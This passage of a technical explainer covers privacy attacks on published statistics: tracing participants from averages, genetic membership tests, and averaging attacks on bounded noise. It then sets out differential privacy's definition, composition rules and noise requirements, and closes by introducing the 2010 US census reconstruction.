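| Published averages | Reference people | Attributes needed | For n = 1,000 | Participants traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | about n | n | 1,000 | nearly all |
| Off by up to α | about log(n)/α² | α²n² | 10,000 if α = 0.1 | about 1/α² |
| Roughly right | 1 | n² | 1,000,000 | at least one |

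An α of 0.1 on this scale is an error of 5 percentage points, or 50 people in a count of 1,000. Reconstruction from a few thousand counts stops working at a smaller error, roughly √1,000, or about 32 people. With n² attributes, the published percentages can be off by 25 points on average, far more than most analysts would accept.

The missing constants matter, however. Suppose a study of 100 people publishes exact averages, and the population's averages are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With one outsider and a guaranteed false positive rate of at most one in a thousand, a typical participant's lead reaches the threshold at about 620,000 attributes, not 10,000. The threshold is cautious because the guarantee must hold whatever figures the curator publishes.

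The method comes from cryptography. A distributor can hide a different pattern of marks in each copy of a film, so that even if several buyers combine their copies into a pirated one, the marks identify at least one of them. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan applied such "fingerprinting codes" to published averages in 2014, but their attacker had to know the population averages very accurately, and those averages had to follow a particular, rather unnatural distribution. Dwork and colleagues removed both requirements and extended the test from yes-or-no attributes to measurements that follow a bell curve. They report that Im and co-workers had obtained similar results from exact regression coefficients.

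### Some participants or all of them

When the averages are inexact, the attacker may catch only some participants, because the curator may not have used everyone's data. Averages computed from a random subsample of about 1/α² people have an error of about α and expose nobody outside the subsample, like the published half of the health survey. The attack with a larger reference sample also catches on the order of 1/α² people. Other mechanisms of the same accuracy therefore expose almost as many people as subsampling does, if there are enough attributes.

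Every participant can be traced if the published figures depend only on the exact averages, as they do when a curator rounds each average or adds independent noise to it. Each participant's expected test score then exceeds an outsider's by the same amount. With about n² log(1/δ) attributes, the test recognises any given participant with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Linked genes, ancestry and well-known averages

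The calculations treat attributes as independent, but people inherit neighbouring SNPs in blocks. Ten SNPs that are always inherited together provide no more evidence than one. If all the SNPs came in blocks of ten, the random variation would be √10, or about three, times as large as the formula predicts, and the attacker would flag too many outsiders. An attacker can drop the redundant SNPs, and the result with 50,000 SNPs suggests that enough would remain. Correlations can also help the attacker. According to Dwork and colleagues, Wang and co-workers used them to attack genetic studies with relatively few SNPs, and also reconstructed some of the patients' SNPs.

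Differences in ancestry are a bigger problem, because the reference people must come from the same population as Anna. Suppose the 1,000-person study recruited in a region where each percentage is 2 points above or below the national figure of 50. If an attacker used the national figures, local residents would score an average of 0.08 points per attribute, including those who weren't in the study. Taking part adds only 0.05. Using more attributes would not help, because both totals grow at the same rate. Homer and colleagues therefore require either a reference population whose ancestry matches that of the mixture and the person, or SNPs whose frequencies vary little between populations. Even with these remedies, the test can still flag a participant's close relatives.

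The theorems for noisy averages also assume that the curator doesn't already know the population averages. A curator who did could publish them instead of the study's own and reveal nothing about the participants. Knowing them approximately can be enough. If each average must lie within a range narrower than the permitted error, the curator can publish the middle of the range. If each must be either 25% or 75%, the curator can publish whichever is closer to the data, and one person's data will almost never change the answer. The theorems exclude both cases by assuming that the possible averages are spread out and smoothly distributed. For many SNPs, public databases already give good estimates for the general population. But a disease study is meant to find the SNPs where patients differ from the general population, and the curator can't know the patients' averages there beforehand.

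### An attacker who already has the record

The test requires the attacker to know Anna's own attributes, which for a genetic study means her DNA data. Green stressed this condition when NIH reopened access to its summary results. NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used such results to match a person to a study, apart from research meant to show it was possible, even though journals and public databases had kept publishing summary results throughout the ten years of restrictions. After two rounds of public comment, NIH judged that the risk was low for most studies and that the benefit to research and medicine was large. As with Diffix, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is low, because an attacker can run the test on their own computer without anyone noticing.

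Defenders of the attack's importance can answer that membership is itself a secret, as it was for the clinic. Anna's genome may show only a raised risk of a disease, while her presence among the patients confirms that she has it. Other people may also hold the necessary data or something close to it. Dwork and colleagues point out that siblings and co-workers know personal details that strangers do not, and that an attacker may obtain missing information years after a release. In Homer and colleagues' two-person mixtures, a mother's or father's genotype was enough to detect their child's DNA. A parent might therefore need only their own genome to detect a child's membership, although the experiments did not show that this works in a mixture of hundreds.

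An attacker must already have the target's data, which limits who could attack a genetic study, mainly to relatives, laboratories, testing companies and anyone willing to test DNA left on a discarded item such as a coffee cup. This supports NIH's decision to open most summary results while keeping controls on studies where membership itself carries a stigma. The requirement protects purchase and location histories less, because shops, phone companies and data brokers already hold those records for millions of people.

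## Differential privacy and the limit it sets on any attacker

A curator who has blocked differencing, reconstruction and membership tests still does not know what the next attacker will try. The survey by Dwork and colleagues describes how cryptographers handle this problem: they define privacy first, then build mechanisms that provably satisfy the definition. Differential privacy is such a definition, and it does not refer to any particular attack.

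### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. For example, the town's health survey with Karl's row and the same survey without it are neighbours. Some papers define neighbours by replacing a row instead of adding or deleting one. A replacement is a deletion followed by an addition, so the same mechanism can have an ε up to twice as large under that convention.

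A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours x and y and every set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

At ε = 0, the release cannot depend on the data. One person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the condition as "ε-indistinguishability" in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006) and treated the choice of ε as a policy question.

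The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random numbers, while the data stay fixed. An exact count therefore fails the condition for every ε, because it returns 83 with probability 1 if Karl's row is included and probability 0 if it is not.

The condition limits the ratio of the two probabilities because a limit on their difference would allow some very bad mechanisms. The 2006 paper's example is a mechanism that picks one person at random and publishes that person's row. With 1,000 respondents, changing Karl's data shifts the probability of any outcome by at most one in a thousand, yet every release exposes somebody. A limit on the ratio rules this out, because Karl's true row has some chance of appearing if he took part and none if he didn't. It rules out publishing a random half of the survey for the same reason.

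Randomised response, a method from 1965, satisfies the definition even though it is forty years older. Each person answers a sensitive question after flipping a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the result. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes 75% of the time, compared with 25% for someone whose true answer is no. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, as Cyffers (2025) points out in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*.

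### Laplace and Gaussian noise

A curator who holds the true data can do better by adding noise only to the result. The scale of the noise depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. A count has sensitivity 1. A histogram has sensitivity 2 under the replacement convention, however many bars it has, because changing one row can lower one bar by 1 and raise another by 1. Sensitivity depends on the query and not on the data, so the curator can publish the scale of the noise without revealing anything about the data.

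The Laplace mechanism draws noise y with a probability density proportional to exp(−ε|y|/sensitivity), which falls by the same factor with each unit of distance from zero. Suppose the department publishes its number of cancer diagnoses at ε = 1, and the true count is 83 with Karl's row and 82 without it. The published count has a 50% chance of exceeding 83 with his row and an 18.4% chance without it, a ratio of exactly e.

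Noise from a bell curve, as in the Gaussian mechanism, does not quite meet the condition. With a standard deviation of 3, a reply of 83 is only 1.06 times as likely with Karl's row as without it. A reply of 100 would be seven times as likely, and the ratio keeps growing without limit as the replies become more extreme. Such replies almost never happen, so a second paper from 2006 added a small allowance δ for them:

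Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

This is (ε, δ)-differential privacy. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) reproduces an exact formula for the Gaussian mechanism. For this count, the formula gives δ ≈ 0.0002 at ε = 1. The same noise also satisfies the condition at ε = 2 with δ of about one in seven billion, so a single (ε, δ) pair only partly describes a mechanism's privacy guarantee.

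The allowance δ has to be far smaller than one over the number of people in the dataset. A mechanism that publishes each row with probability δ, and publishes nothing else, satisfies the condition with ε = 0. With 1,000 respondents and δ = 1/1,000, the department could expect to publish one person's complete row.

### Post-processing, composition and groups

No computation on a release can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. If the department rounds a noisy 83.4 to 83, the rounded figure has the same ε. This property, called post-processing, also covers attacks, because an attack is a computation on the release.

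Under the composition rule, the ε values of several releases from the same data add up, and so do their δ values. If the department publishes its number of diagnoses and its number of smokers at ε = 1 each, the pair has ε = 2. The rule still holds if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. It also covers an attacker who asks the same question a hundred times to average away the noise. At ε = 1 per reply, the average of a hundred Laplace replies has an error of about 0.14, small enough to distinguish 83 from 82 almost every time. The hundred replies together have ε = 100, which is a worthless guarantee. Dwork and colleagues compared ε to a budget that queries use up, and the comparison is still common.

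Simple addition is often too pessimistic, because the losses from different replies partly cancel. For k mechanisms that each satisfy ε-differential privacy, a theorem from 2010 gives a total of

kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

for any δ the curator is willing to accept. A hundred queries at ε = 0.1 add up to 10 under the simple rule, but to about 6.3 under this one if δ is one in a million. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked out the exact worst case and a set of mechanisms that reaches it. Many older privacy rules have no counterpart to either result. Under k-anonymity, for instance, every published record must share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Cyffers notes that two releases from the same dataset can each satisfy this and together single someone out.

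Group privacy extends the guarantee to several people at once. For k people the factor is e^(kε), so a household of four in a release with ε = 1 has the protection of ε = 4. The same rule shows why a curator cannot just choose a very small ε. At ε = 0.0001, replacing all 1,000 respondents would change the probability of any release by at most 10.5%, so readers could learn almost nothing about the town from it.

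### Why a limit on tests is a limit on attacks

The case for differential privacy as a defence against every attack has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack that succeeds against a person amounts to a test that tells a dataset containing that person's real data from a neighbouring one.
2. Differential privacy limits how well any test can tell neighbouring datasets apart, whatever the attacker knows or can compute.
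3. So differential privacy limits every attack.

A membership inference attack is a test, since the attacker is deciding between the dataset with Anna's row and the one without it. An accurate reconstruction attack also provides a test. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who knows every record but one and has two candidates for the last. If the attacker can reconstruct the missing record accurately, they can identify the right candidate by picking the one closer to the reconstruction. So if no test can separate the candidates, no accurate reconstruction is possible. An attack on a whole column is a collection of such tests, one per person.

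The insurer that raised its estimate of Mr S's risk has not run such a test, because it would have reached the same conclusion without his row. On the baseline view of a privacy breach, an attack is such a test almost by definition. Anyone who thinks Mr S has suffered a breach should reject that premise, and the argument then fails to show that differential privacy protects him.

The claim about tests follows from the definition in a couple of lines. Take any procedure that looks at a release and declares Anna "in" or "out", and let S be the set of releases for which it declares "in". The true positive rate is the probability that the release falls in S when her data are present, and the false positive rate is the probability that it does so when they are absent. Putting both into the definition gives

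TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The proof works for every possible S, so it does not matter how the attacker arrived at it. The attacker may have unlimited computing power, the other 999 rows, the mechanism's source code and any data that leak in ten years' time. Only the random numbers the mechanism drew must stay secret. Earlier definitions from the same line of research assumed an attacker who knew the whole database except one row. Dwork and colleagues pointed out in their 2006 paper that the new definition covers an attacker with any amount of prior knowledge.

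Running the argument again with the "out" releases, and with the two datasets exchanged, gives a limit at the other end of the scale:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

Kairouz and colleagues proved the converse, that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every test on every pair of neighbours obeys both inequalities. Privacy audits use these inequalities to check a curator's claims. As *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) explains, a test whose measured error rates violate the inequalities puts a lower bound on the true privacy loss.

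### How much a membership attacker can gain

Suppose the attacker faces even odds, with Anna in the data half the time. Their accuracy is one minus the average of the false positive rate and the rate of missed members. Adding the two inequalities together gives

accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1),

which for a negligible δ is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table also gives the highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommended. The last column applies to the clinic from the invented town, where 2.5% of adults are patients. It shows how sure an attacker can become that a given adult is one, since a release can multiply the odds by at most e^ε.

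| ε | Best accuracy at even odds | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Chance of being a patient, up from 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.74% | 16% |
| 4 | 98% | 5.5% | 58% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 98.7% |

At ε = 1 the guarantee is strong, because an attacker who wrongly flags no more than one outsider in a thousand will catch at most 27 patients in 10,000. At ε = 8 it is practically empty, because it allows for an attacker who is almost never wrong. As long as ε stays below about 6.6, an attacker targeting this clinic cannot reach the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues require of a reliable attack.

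These figures are ceilings, and a mechanism may leak much less. Randomised response reaches its ceiling. At ε = ln 3 the formula gives 75%, and 75% of the answers are true. For the Laplace count at ε = 1, the best possible test flags Karl when the reply is above 82.5 and is right 69.7% of the time, against a ceiling of 73%. The gap is wider for Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 3, the best test is right only 56.6% of the time, but a curator who reported just "ε = 1, δ = 0.0002" would have to concede that an attacker might be right 73% of the time.

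Kulynych and colleagues avoid this loss by working with a mechanism's whole trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed members for each false positive rate. Their main example is the set of state-level tables from the 2020 US census, which satisfies differential privacy with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard analysis based on those two numbers allows an attribute-inference attacker to beat the baseline by more than 99 percentage points, while the full curve limits the gain to 52, which is still large. For an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the gain below 0.001 points. That figure makes the mechanism look more protective than it is, because always answering "no" is already right 99.99% of the time, so no attacker could gain more than 0.01 points. The tighter analysis matters to anyone deciding how much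 accuracy to give up. In one text-classification task with a fixed limit on risk, it let them reach 70% accuracy, compared with 52% under an older method.

### Recovering a column of coin flips

The same reasoning applies to the attacker of Dinur and Nissim, who wants a whole column of yes-or-no secrets. Suppose each person's bit is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 before the release. After the release, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a 1 as 1/(1 + r), where r is the probability of this release if the bit is 0 divided by its probability if the bit is 1. Differential privacy keeps r between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the attacker's best guess of each bit is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the same limit as for membership.

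*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* takes the bits one at a time and shows that the limit on each holds even if the attacker has been told all the earlier ones. The attacker is therefore no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than to get at least that many heads from n biased coins.

The attacker can expect to recover nine-tenths of the column only if e^ε/(1 + e^ε) ≥ 0.9, which requires e^ε ≥ 9, or ε ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Below that value, no mechanism with negligible δ can be "blatantly nonprivate" in the sense of the survey by Dwork and colleagues, because an attack that recovered nine-tenths of every possible column would also do so for random ones. For 1,000 respondents at ε = 1, the attacker can expect at most 731 correct answers, and 900 is twelve standard deviations above that. Luck matters more near the threshold. At ε = 2, the attacker can expect at most 881 correct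 answers, and one who achieves that average would reach 900 about 3% of the time.

### Secrets with many possible values

Balle and colleagues studied how well differential privacy protects a record that, unlike a yes-or-no secret, an attacker is unlikely to guess, such as a photograph or an account number. They call a mechanism reconstruction robust if, whatever the other records are, no attack can reconstruct the unknown record to within a chosen error with more than a chosen probability. The permitted error depends on the harm to be prevented, since a reconstructed photograph of a car can have the wrong background and still show a legible number plate.

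Let κ be the attacker's chance of success with the best guess they can make from everything they know before the release. If the mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy, their chance after the release is at most κe^ε.

The proof compares the real dataset with one in which a fixed dummy record replaces the target's. A release computed from the dummy dataset contains no information about the secret, so an attack on it succeeds with probability at most κ. For any value of the secret, the attack is at most e^ε times as likely to produce that value from the real release as from the dummy one. Averaging over the secret's possible values shows that the attack on the real release succeeds with probability at most κe^ε.

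When the secret is equally likely to be any of K values, a slightly sharper limit on an attacker's chance of guessing it is e^ε/(K − 1 + e^ε). With K = 2, this is the limit for one bit. Randomised response over K options reaches the limit exactly, so no smaller one holds in general.

| Secret | Before the release | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 50% | 73% | 98% | 99.97% |
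| Four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 23% |
| Ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 3.4 million |

At ε = 8, the same mechanism may let an attacker tell almost without error whether Anna's record was in the data, yet leave only about 3 chances in 10 million of recovering a ten-digit number from that record. Balle and colleagues consider records made up of d measurements, where the attacker knows only a limit on the measurements' overall size. They show that the chance of a close reconstruction shrinks exponentially as d grows, even if ε grows too, provided it grows more slowly than d.

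Cyffers makes a similar point with emoji. At an ε of ln 3, randomised response gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question 75% of the time, but it reports a person's true favourite out of 3,790 emoji less than 0.1% of the time. Reporting the right emoji 75% of the time would take an ε of about 9.3. She concludes that intuitions from simple yes-or-no cases usually overstate the risk in more complex ones. That is fair for reconstruction, but it doesn't apply to the clinic's patients, whose secret has two possible values however complex the rest of their records are.

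The protection for long secrets also depends on how little the attacker already knows. Someone who knows nine of the ten digits has only ten candidates left, and at ε = 8 the ceiling on their success is 99.7%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a curator could make a weak mechanism look safe by assuming an unrealistically low κ, and they ask for baselines that reflect plausible attackers. Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who has narrowed a record down to two candidates, one of them e^ε times as likely as the other. They prove that a mechanism must satisfy ε-differential privacy to guarantee that no release ever lets such an attacker do better than naming the likelier candidate, for any pair of candidates and any set of other records.

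### What has to hold in practice

The mathematics is not in dispute, but it protects people only if ε is small enough for the threat they face. The survey by Dwork and colleagues recommends a constant no larger than 1, and slides from NIST describe this limit as the traditional rule of thumb. Kulynych and colleagues report that values up to 10 are common in deep learning. Cyffers argues that the difficulty of choosing ε is no reason to prefer other methods, because judging privacy risk in context is hard under any of them. A method without a stated ε still has this problem, and may just hide it. But an ε of 8 still doesn't guarantee protection against membership inference. A curator who chooses that value needs other evidence that membership is protected, or a reason to think it isn't sensitive.

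The guarantee holds only if the software also does what the proof assumes. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations of their guarantees.

For a stated ε to apply to a person, the unit of privacy has to cover all of that person's data. If a hospital protects each visit at ε = 1 and Anna has visited twenty times, group privacy guarantees her only ε = 20. Kulynych and colleagues raise the same problem for language models trained on web pages, where the practical unit is a document and one person's details may appear in many documents.

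Finally, someone has to count all the releases, because composition applies to every use of a person's data, including uses by organisations that don't know about each other. If the clinic and an insurer each publish statistics on the same patients at ε = 1, the combined guarantee for those patients is ε = 2, even though each organisation can truthfully report ε = 1.

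## How the noise of differential privacy compares with the noise that stops the attacks

Whether differential privacy adds more noise than the attacks can tolerate, and how much more, depends on how many counts the curator publishes and how many people they cover.

### 10,000 counts over 10,000 people

Suppose a curator holds 10,000 yes-or-no attributes for each of n = 10,000 people and publishes the k = 10,000 counts of people who have each one. About half the population has each attribute. The curator wants ε = 1 with δ at one in a million and adds independent bell-curve noise to every count. These amounts are all standard deviations or typical errors per count:

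- The sampling error is √(10,000 × ¼), or 50.
- Efficient reconstruction stops working at errors around √n, or 100. The guarantee that Dwork and colleagues prove for Dwork and Yekhanin's attack covers only errors below √n/13, or about 8, and needs 2n counts.
- Membership inference stops working at around √k, also 100. One person changes each count by at most 1, and an attacker who combines k counts gets a signal of at most √k.
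- The Gaussian mechanism adds √k × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, or about 530.

In this case, differential privacy adds more noise than is needed to stop the attacks. The noise is five times each of the two thresholds and ten times the sampling error. The usual formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives slightly more noise than necessary, and an exact calculation lowers the 530 to about 420.

The thresholds are not sharp, however, and they depend on what the attacker knows. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, derived how well the best possible membership test does against published averages. If Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z, then

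TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + s),

where s is the strength of the person's signal relative to the noise. For an attacker who knows the population averages, s is 50/√(50² + σ²) in this example, where σ is the curator's noise. The 50² is there because the other participants' data also hide the target. In simulations with 1,000 people and 5,000 attributes, the formula closely matched the measured rates. An attacker who knows everyone else's row can subtract it, which leaves only the curator's noise, and s rises to as much as 100/σ.

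The table gives the true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also gives the share of a column of coin flips that Dwork and Yekhanin's attack would recover from 10,000 counts, each covering half the list, with the same noise. Guessing would recover 50%.

| Noise per count | Column recovered | Members caught, attacker knows population averages | Members caught, attacker knows all other rows |
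|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.8% | 100% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.8% | 100% |
| 50 | 69% | 0.9% | 14% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 530 | 52% | 0.14% | 0.19% |

The attack recovers nine-tenths of the column only while the noise stays below about 20, so "around √n" overstates the limit about fivefold. The proven limit of 8 is even lower because it has to hold even if the curator chooses the errors that hinder the attack most.

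The membership columns differ much more. An attacker who knows only the population averages identifies few members even from exact counts. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) puts the minimum number of attributes such an attacker needs at about n + n²ρ², where ρ measures the added noise relative to the spread of a single attribute. With exact counts the minimum is about n, so k = n only just meets it. With noise of 530, the attacker would need about 1.1 million attributes. The √k threshold matters mainly for an attacker who knows most of the other rows, or when k is much larger than n.

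Membership is also easier to infer for some people than for others. In Azize and Basu's formula for exact averages, having an attribute shared by 1% of the population adds 99 times as much to s² as having one shared by half. The Gaussian mechanism does not adjust for these differences and adds enough noise to protect the most exposed person.

### What the noisy table is still good for

Noise of 530 in 10,000 is 5.3 percentage points, which makes each published percentage about as accurate as a poll of 88 people. A reader can tell an attribute that 70% of people have from one that 40% have, but not 52% from 48%. Averages over many attributes are more accurate because independent noise partly cancels, so the mean of 100 counts has noise of 53. A search for the most extreme attributes is less reliable, because the largest of 10,000 errors will be around 2,000.

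The noise would matter less with more people, because it depends on the number of counts and not on n. If the same 10,000 counts covered a million people, the noise would still be 530, or 0.05 percentage points, close to the sampling error of 500. With 10,000 people, the curator can publish about 89 counts before the noise exceeds the sampling error. The noise is therefore mostly a problem for those who want many counts about a small group.

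### "Free at the limit"

Dwork and colleagues nevertheless describe differential privacy as "free at the limit". For about n counts, stopping reconstruction takes errors of order √n, and the Gaussian mechanism can provide differential privacy with errors of that order. With many more than n² counts, an attacker can trace participants even if every count is off by a fixed fraction of n. The Gaussian mechanism can answer about n² counts with errors of that size. A curator who already adds enough noise to stop these two attacks can therefore get protection against all other attacks without adding more noise, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

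*Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) describes an earlier result by Nikolov, Talwar and Zhang that supports this for any fixed set of counting queries, not just the worst ones. If the dataset is large enough, a curator can tailor Gaussian noise to the queries and come within logarithmic factors of the least error that differential privacy allows. The earlier paper's lower bound on the error comes from reconstruction.

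The constants are large at realistic sizes, though. If the curator of the 10,000 counts cut the noise to 50, the same as the sampling error, the exact guarantee would be about ε = 11 at the same δ, and with noise of 100 it would be about 4.9. Dwork and colleagues illustrate the n² result with an error of 1%. For 10,000 people, n² is 100 million counts, but at ε = 1 the Gaussian mechanism can answer only about 360 with that error. The theorem correctly describes how the number of counts grows with n, but it is a poor guide to how many a curator can publish.

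A better mechanism would not remove the extra factor of five. Steinke and Ullman (2015) proved in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* that any differentially private method for this kind of table has an average error of at least a constant times √(k ln(1/δ))/ε per count. Their proof uses group privacy. A mechanism with a tiny δ still gives some protection to a group of about ln(1/δ)/ε people, which is 14 in this example. They took a dataset with one-fourteenth as many distinct people, copied each row 14 times and ran a tracing attack on the result. Fewer distinct people are easier to trace, so the mechanism must add more noise to protect them.

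They did find a way to reduce the largest errors. Their method adds bell-curve noise, then uses a little of the privacy budget to find and correct the few least accurate answers.

The extra noise better protects participants from an attacker who knows all the other rows. At a noise of 100, this attacker flags a participant 18 times as often as a non-participant. At 530, the attacker does so less than twice as often. A curator who only wants known attacks to perform badly could reasonably decide that the added protection isn't worth the loss of accuracy.

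But the attacks researchers have tried may understate the risk. Haghifam and colleagues studied normally distributed data in which the attacker doesn't know how the attributes are correlated. When the curator's noise exceeds the sampling error, a successful attacker may need a reference sample much larger than the dataset. For noise of 530 over 10,000 people, their formula gives about 1.1 million reference people. Existing attacks use only about as many reference people as there are people in the dataset, and they gain nothing from more. A curator who tests a release with these attacks could therefore miss what a better-informed attacker could do.

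### Counts that need much less noise

The limit of √k applies when one person can affect all k counts. In a histogram, each person is in a single cell, so at ε = 1 the curator can add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to every cell, whether there are ten cells or 10,000. Haitner, Mazor and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy*, note that a curator who holds all the data can estimate the correlation between two yes-or-no columns with an error of about 1/ε. If two organisations hold one column each and neither trusts the other with its data, the error rises to around √n, unless they use cryptography to compute the answer jointly.

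A person with a low income is in every count of the form "how many people earn less than x?", so with 10,000 cut-offs, independent noise would again be 530. The curator can reduce the error by dividing the income range into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, through 14 levels, and adding noise to the count in each interval. Each person is in one interval per level, so noise of about 20 per interval is enough. Any threshold count is the sum of the counts in at most 14 intervals, which gives an error of at most about 74. For a million people and a million cut-offs, the same method gives an error of about 106, compared with a √n of 1,000 and independent noise of 5,300.

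Other methods take advantage of each person's record being short. If everyone has 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are only about a million possible records, and answers to different questions constrain one another. The error can then grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of questions. For a million questions about 10,000 people, adding independent noise to each answer would give an error of 5,300, which is too large to be useful. Lyu and Talwar's formula gives about 1,400, multiplied by a constant that they do not specify. They also prove that, for the hardest sets of questions, no differentially private method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

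They found an exception for random questions, where a coin flip decides whether each possible type of record counts. The Gaussian mechanism is the best choice, up to a constant factor, if n is larger than about k/√(ln N), where N is the number of possible types. With a million types and 10,000 questions, that is around 2,700 people. Below roughly k/ln N, or 720 people, an average error of order √n is enough no matter how many questions the analyst asks. To achieve this, the curator publishes noisy numbers only for types that many people share. The other types are rare enough that their contributions to a random question mostly cancel, so leaving them out adds an error of only about √n. Preventing reconstruction also requires error of order √n, so in this range differential privacy needs no more noise than that, up to a constant factor.

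A curator might instead try to avoid the limits by answering a few questions accurately and the rest badly. Haitner and colleagues showed that this can also violate differential privacy. For a dataset of n people, their attack succeeds if the error is at most ℓ on a share 300ℓ/√n of random questions, where each person counts as plus or minus one. With nine million people, the attack succeeds if a tenth of the answers are within 1 of the truth. With 10,000 people, the required share for the same error is above 100%, so the theorem does not apply.

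### Enough noise of the wrong kind

The thresholds concern the size of the error, but a distortion can be large enough to meet them and still reveal whether someone is in the data. Suppose an agency rounds each of the 10,000 counts to the nearest thousand. The typical error is about 290, well above 100. But if the true counts are spread evenly, removing one person changes the rounded figure for about one in a thousand of the counts that include them. Karl is in about half the counts, so removing his row would change about five published figures. An attacker who knew everyone else's row could work out the table with and without him and see which one the agency had published.

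Random noise can fail too if it has a fixed maximum. Suppose an attacker knows that an agency never changes a count by more than 2, and sees published counts of 3 women, 2 men and 11 people in total. The counts of women and men add up to 6 less than the total, which is possible only if each is 2 too low and the total is 2 too high. The true figures must therefore be 5, 4 and 9. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (Bach, 2020) gives this example.

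TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, lets users build their own tables from census data. It adds bounded noise, returns zero for small groups and repeats the same noise whenever two queries cover the same people. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes an attack on such systems that first finds the hidden bound on the noise and then removes the noise. As in Diffix, repeated noise blocks simple averaging, but the attacker can split the group in two by sex, by age or by another attribute, and add the two counts each time. Every split gives the same true total with different noise. If the noise in each count has a variance of 2, the average over 100 splits has a standard error of 0.2, and rounding it gives the right total about 99% of the time.

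### Whether an ordinary release needs all this

Bach, who works at the EU's statistical office, argues that these attacks do not justify strict differential privacy for a census. TableBuilder is vulnerable because users choose the tables. A statistical office that publishes a fixed set of tables can count beforehand the ways to calculate each figure. Bach counted them for the 103 population tables planned for the 2021 EU census. There are 2,775 ways to calculate the total population with independent noise if the office reuses the same noise when a cell appears in several tables, and 6,378 if it doesn't.

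Bach estimates that noise with a variance of about 3, or a standard deviation of 1.7, keeps an attacker's chance of averaging out the noise on any given count below 68%. Strict differential privacy, with δ = 0 and ε = 1, would need noise of about 3,900 on each count, because under the simple composition rule the noise grows in proportion to the number of overlapping answers. Bach points out that noise growing with the square root of that number is enough to stop reconstruction. He also shows that capping the noise at a fixed maximum is fairly safe if the maximum is well above the typical noise. With a variance of 2 and a maximum of 5, the chance that a given breakdown by sex reveals its true values is about one in ten million.

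Much of the gap comes from setting δ to zero. With δ at one in a million, the Gaussian mechanism would need noise of about 280 instead of 3,900. That is still over 100 times Bach's figure, and it would do the most damage to statistics for small places. But a 68% chance of recovering a count is weak protection for a sensitive count. Bach answers that the attacker would have less than a 0.03% chance of getting all 21 figures in an age table right, but an attacker may need only one of them.

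The main reply to Bach is that differential privacy composes, so the office can account for several releases from the same records by adding up their privacy losses. Bach's calculation covers only one list of tables and the ways he found of averaging their noise. If the office later fills a special request or publishes another set of tables from those records, it has to repeat his analysis for all the releases together, and it may still miss an attack that nobody has thought of.

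The same accounting shows that Bach's proposal relies heavily on the attacker not knowing other people's records. One person appears in 2,775 counts, each with independent noise of 1.7, so an attacker who knew all the other records would have a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise. Nobody knows every record in a national census, but someone in a small village might know the other records in its table, because they belong to neighbours.

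If a release is small, the curator can provide both a privacy guarantee and useful figures. For ten counts over 10,000 people at ε = 1, the Gaussian mechanism adds noise of about 17, a third of the sampling error. Bach's objection is strongest for censuses, because they have many overlapping tables and their users want exact figures for small places.

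## The reconstruction of the 2010 US census and the dispute over noise

The US Census Bureau counted 308.7 million people in 2010 and published more than 150 billion statistics about them. Most of the tables gave figures down to census blocks, the Bureau's smallest geographic areas, which had about 50 residents on average and sometimes only one. The Bureau later tried to reconstruct individual records from its own tables, as an outsider might. Abowd, Adams and colleagues, who carried out the attack as Bureau employees or contractors, describe it in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023).

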